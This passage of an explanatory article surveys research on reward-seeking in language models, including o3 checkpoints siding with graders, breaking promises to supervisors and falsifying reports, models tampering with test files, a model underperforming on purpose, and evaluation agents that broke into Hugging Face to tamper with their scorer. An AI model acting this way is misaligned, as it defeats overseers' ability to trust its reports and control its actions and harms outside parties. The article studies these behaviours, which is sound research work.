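The maze agents had no concept of a grader, so their behaviour can't show whether a system that understands its training will pursue reward. Højmark and colleagues, from OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, tested this by changing what language models believed about their graders.

They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and training manuals, that described a world in which the grader preferred one coding style and users preferred the opposite. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and another copy on a set with the preferences swapped. If $R$ is how often a copy uses the style in question, the result is the difference

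$$R(\text{grader for, users against}) - R(\text{grader against, users for})$$

which is positive if the model sides with the grader. The documents have to set the two against each other. In earlier trials, models that learned what one authority liked often concluded that the others would like it too.

The styles were matters of taste, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. Højmark and colleagues first tried the method on three models they had trained, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right authority, but on three of four sets of tasks the model trained to please users slightly favored the grader's preferences.

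They then examined four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models sided with the grader more often as training went on, whether the grader conflicted with users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The increase was clear on two of the four main evaluations, and results were mixed on the other two.

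Another experiment tested a choice that matters more. A model promised its supervisor not to use a certain tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish its task. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

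The change in beliefs multiplied the odds of a broken promise by about 2 at the early checkpoint and by nearly 70 at the late one. A test that tempted the models to falsify reports showed a similar pattern.

Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks until they learned to edit the test files. On one coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5. The documents never mentioned test files, so learning to tamper with them seems to have made these models more attentive to graders in general.

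According to Højmark and colleagues, Anthropic reported that steering Claude Fable 5 against its internal representation of a grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward.

### How far does this evidence go?

The o3 results are the best evidence so far that reinforcement learning can make a language model follow its grader against its developers' known wishes, but they fall well short of showing that the model will seize its reward. A model that uses the quotation marks its grader rewards earns reward without interfering with the grader, and would not pass Turner's test.

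The results come from a single training run, mostly on short coding tasks, and from checkpoints without the safety training that a released model receives. Højmark and colleagues had also altered the copies they tested. At the early checkpoint, both sets of documents about honesty made promise-breaking rarer, probably because they drew attention to keeping promises. The documents therefore did more than change one belief, though this effect can't easily explain the large gap between the two late copies.

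*11 open empirical problems in reward seeking*, a follow-up post by the same team, describes a strange side effect of trying to teach Kimi K2.5 that its developers would remove its abilities if it scored too well. The altered model sometimes believed that they had already removed them, and did badly on purpose because it thought it was no longer clever enough.

In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, the model is told to give an odd or an even number, but a field labelled "reward" contains a hint that the other kind will score better. The late o3 checkpoint followed the hint more often than the early one. It also responded to labels such as "score" and "grade", but not to "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just obeying any hint. It sometimes followed the hint even when told that doing so was misaligned or that a person would review its reasoning.

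The released version of o3 followed the hint less often than the late checkpoint did. This counts against the idea that a learned tendency to seek reward must survive into the released model. Readers of the post disagreed about the cause. Safety training may have weakened the tendency, or it may have taught the model to recognise when somebody was testing for it.

### Why OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face

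In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was running through a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent AI evaluator METR, covers about 1,200 agents that contacted one another although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the automated scorer worked, rather than stealing answers.

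Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were looking for a general way to get a passing score anyway. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, says the agents most often joined to learn how to trick the scorer or tamper with it. Others joined to look for solutions to particular tasks or to get shared resources. The agents recognised that the attack fell outside their assignment.

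Turner had written in 2025 that the cheating seen so far almost purely exploited poor specifications. These agents went further and worked on ways to alter both the scoring process and the records they thought it would read. They pursued a score separately from the task, with far more effort and coordination than in any of the experiments above.

They still didn't behave quite like Ring and Orseau's reward-seeking agent, which values only its own reward. Some risked failing their own tasks so that others could learn about the scorer, and METR reports that the agents were generally inclined to help peers. But agents recruiting volunteers often picked ones with little budget left, which had less to lose, and this weakens the evidence against reward-seeking. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training, so the incident doesn't show that rewards for high scores caused it.

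### Reward as an end or as a means

A model might please its grader because it values approval, or because approval protects some other goal, for example by keeping its developers from changing it. Ring and Orseau's agent has only the first motive. The experiments by Højmark and colleagues can't distinguish between the two, though *11 open empirical problems in reward seeking* suggests that current models probably please graders without an ulterior motive. The post about the toy environment is more cautious, and says of the late o3 checkpoint that "we can't tell what it is". According to Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, several motives close to reward-seeking are at least about as plausible and carry different risks.

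The follow-up post proposes testing why a model seeks approval by changing its beliefs about whether its graders can affect its long-term goals, while leaving its beliefs about their preferences unchanged. A model that values approval for its own sake should keep pleasing graders it believes are powerless. A model that uses approval to protect another goal should behave well only as long as it believes its graders can affect that goal.
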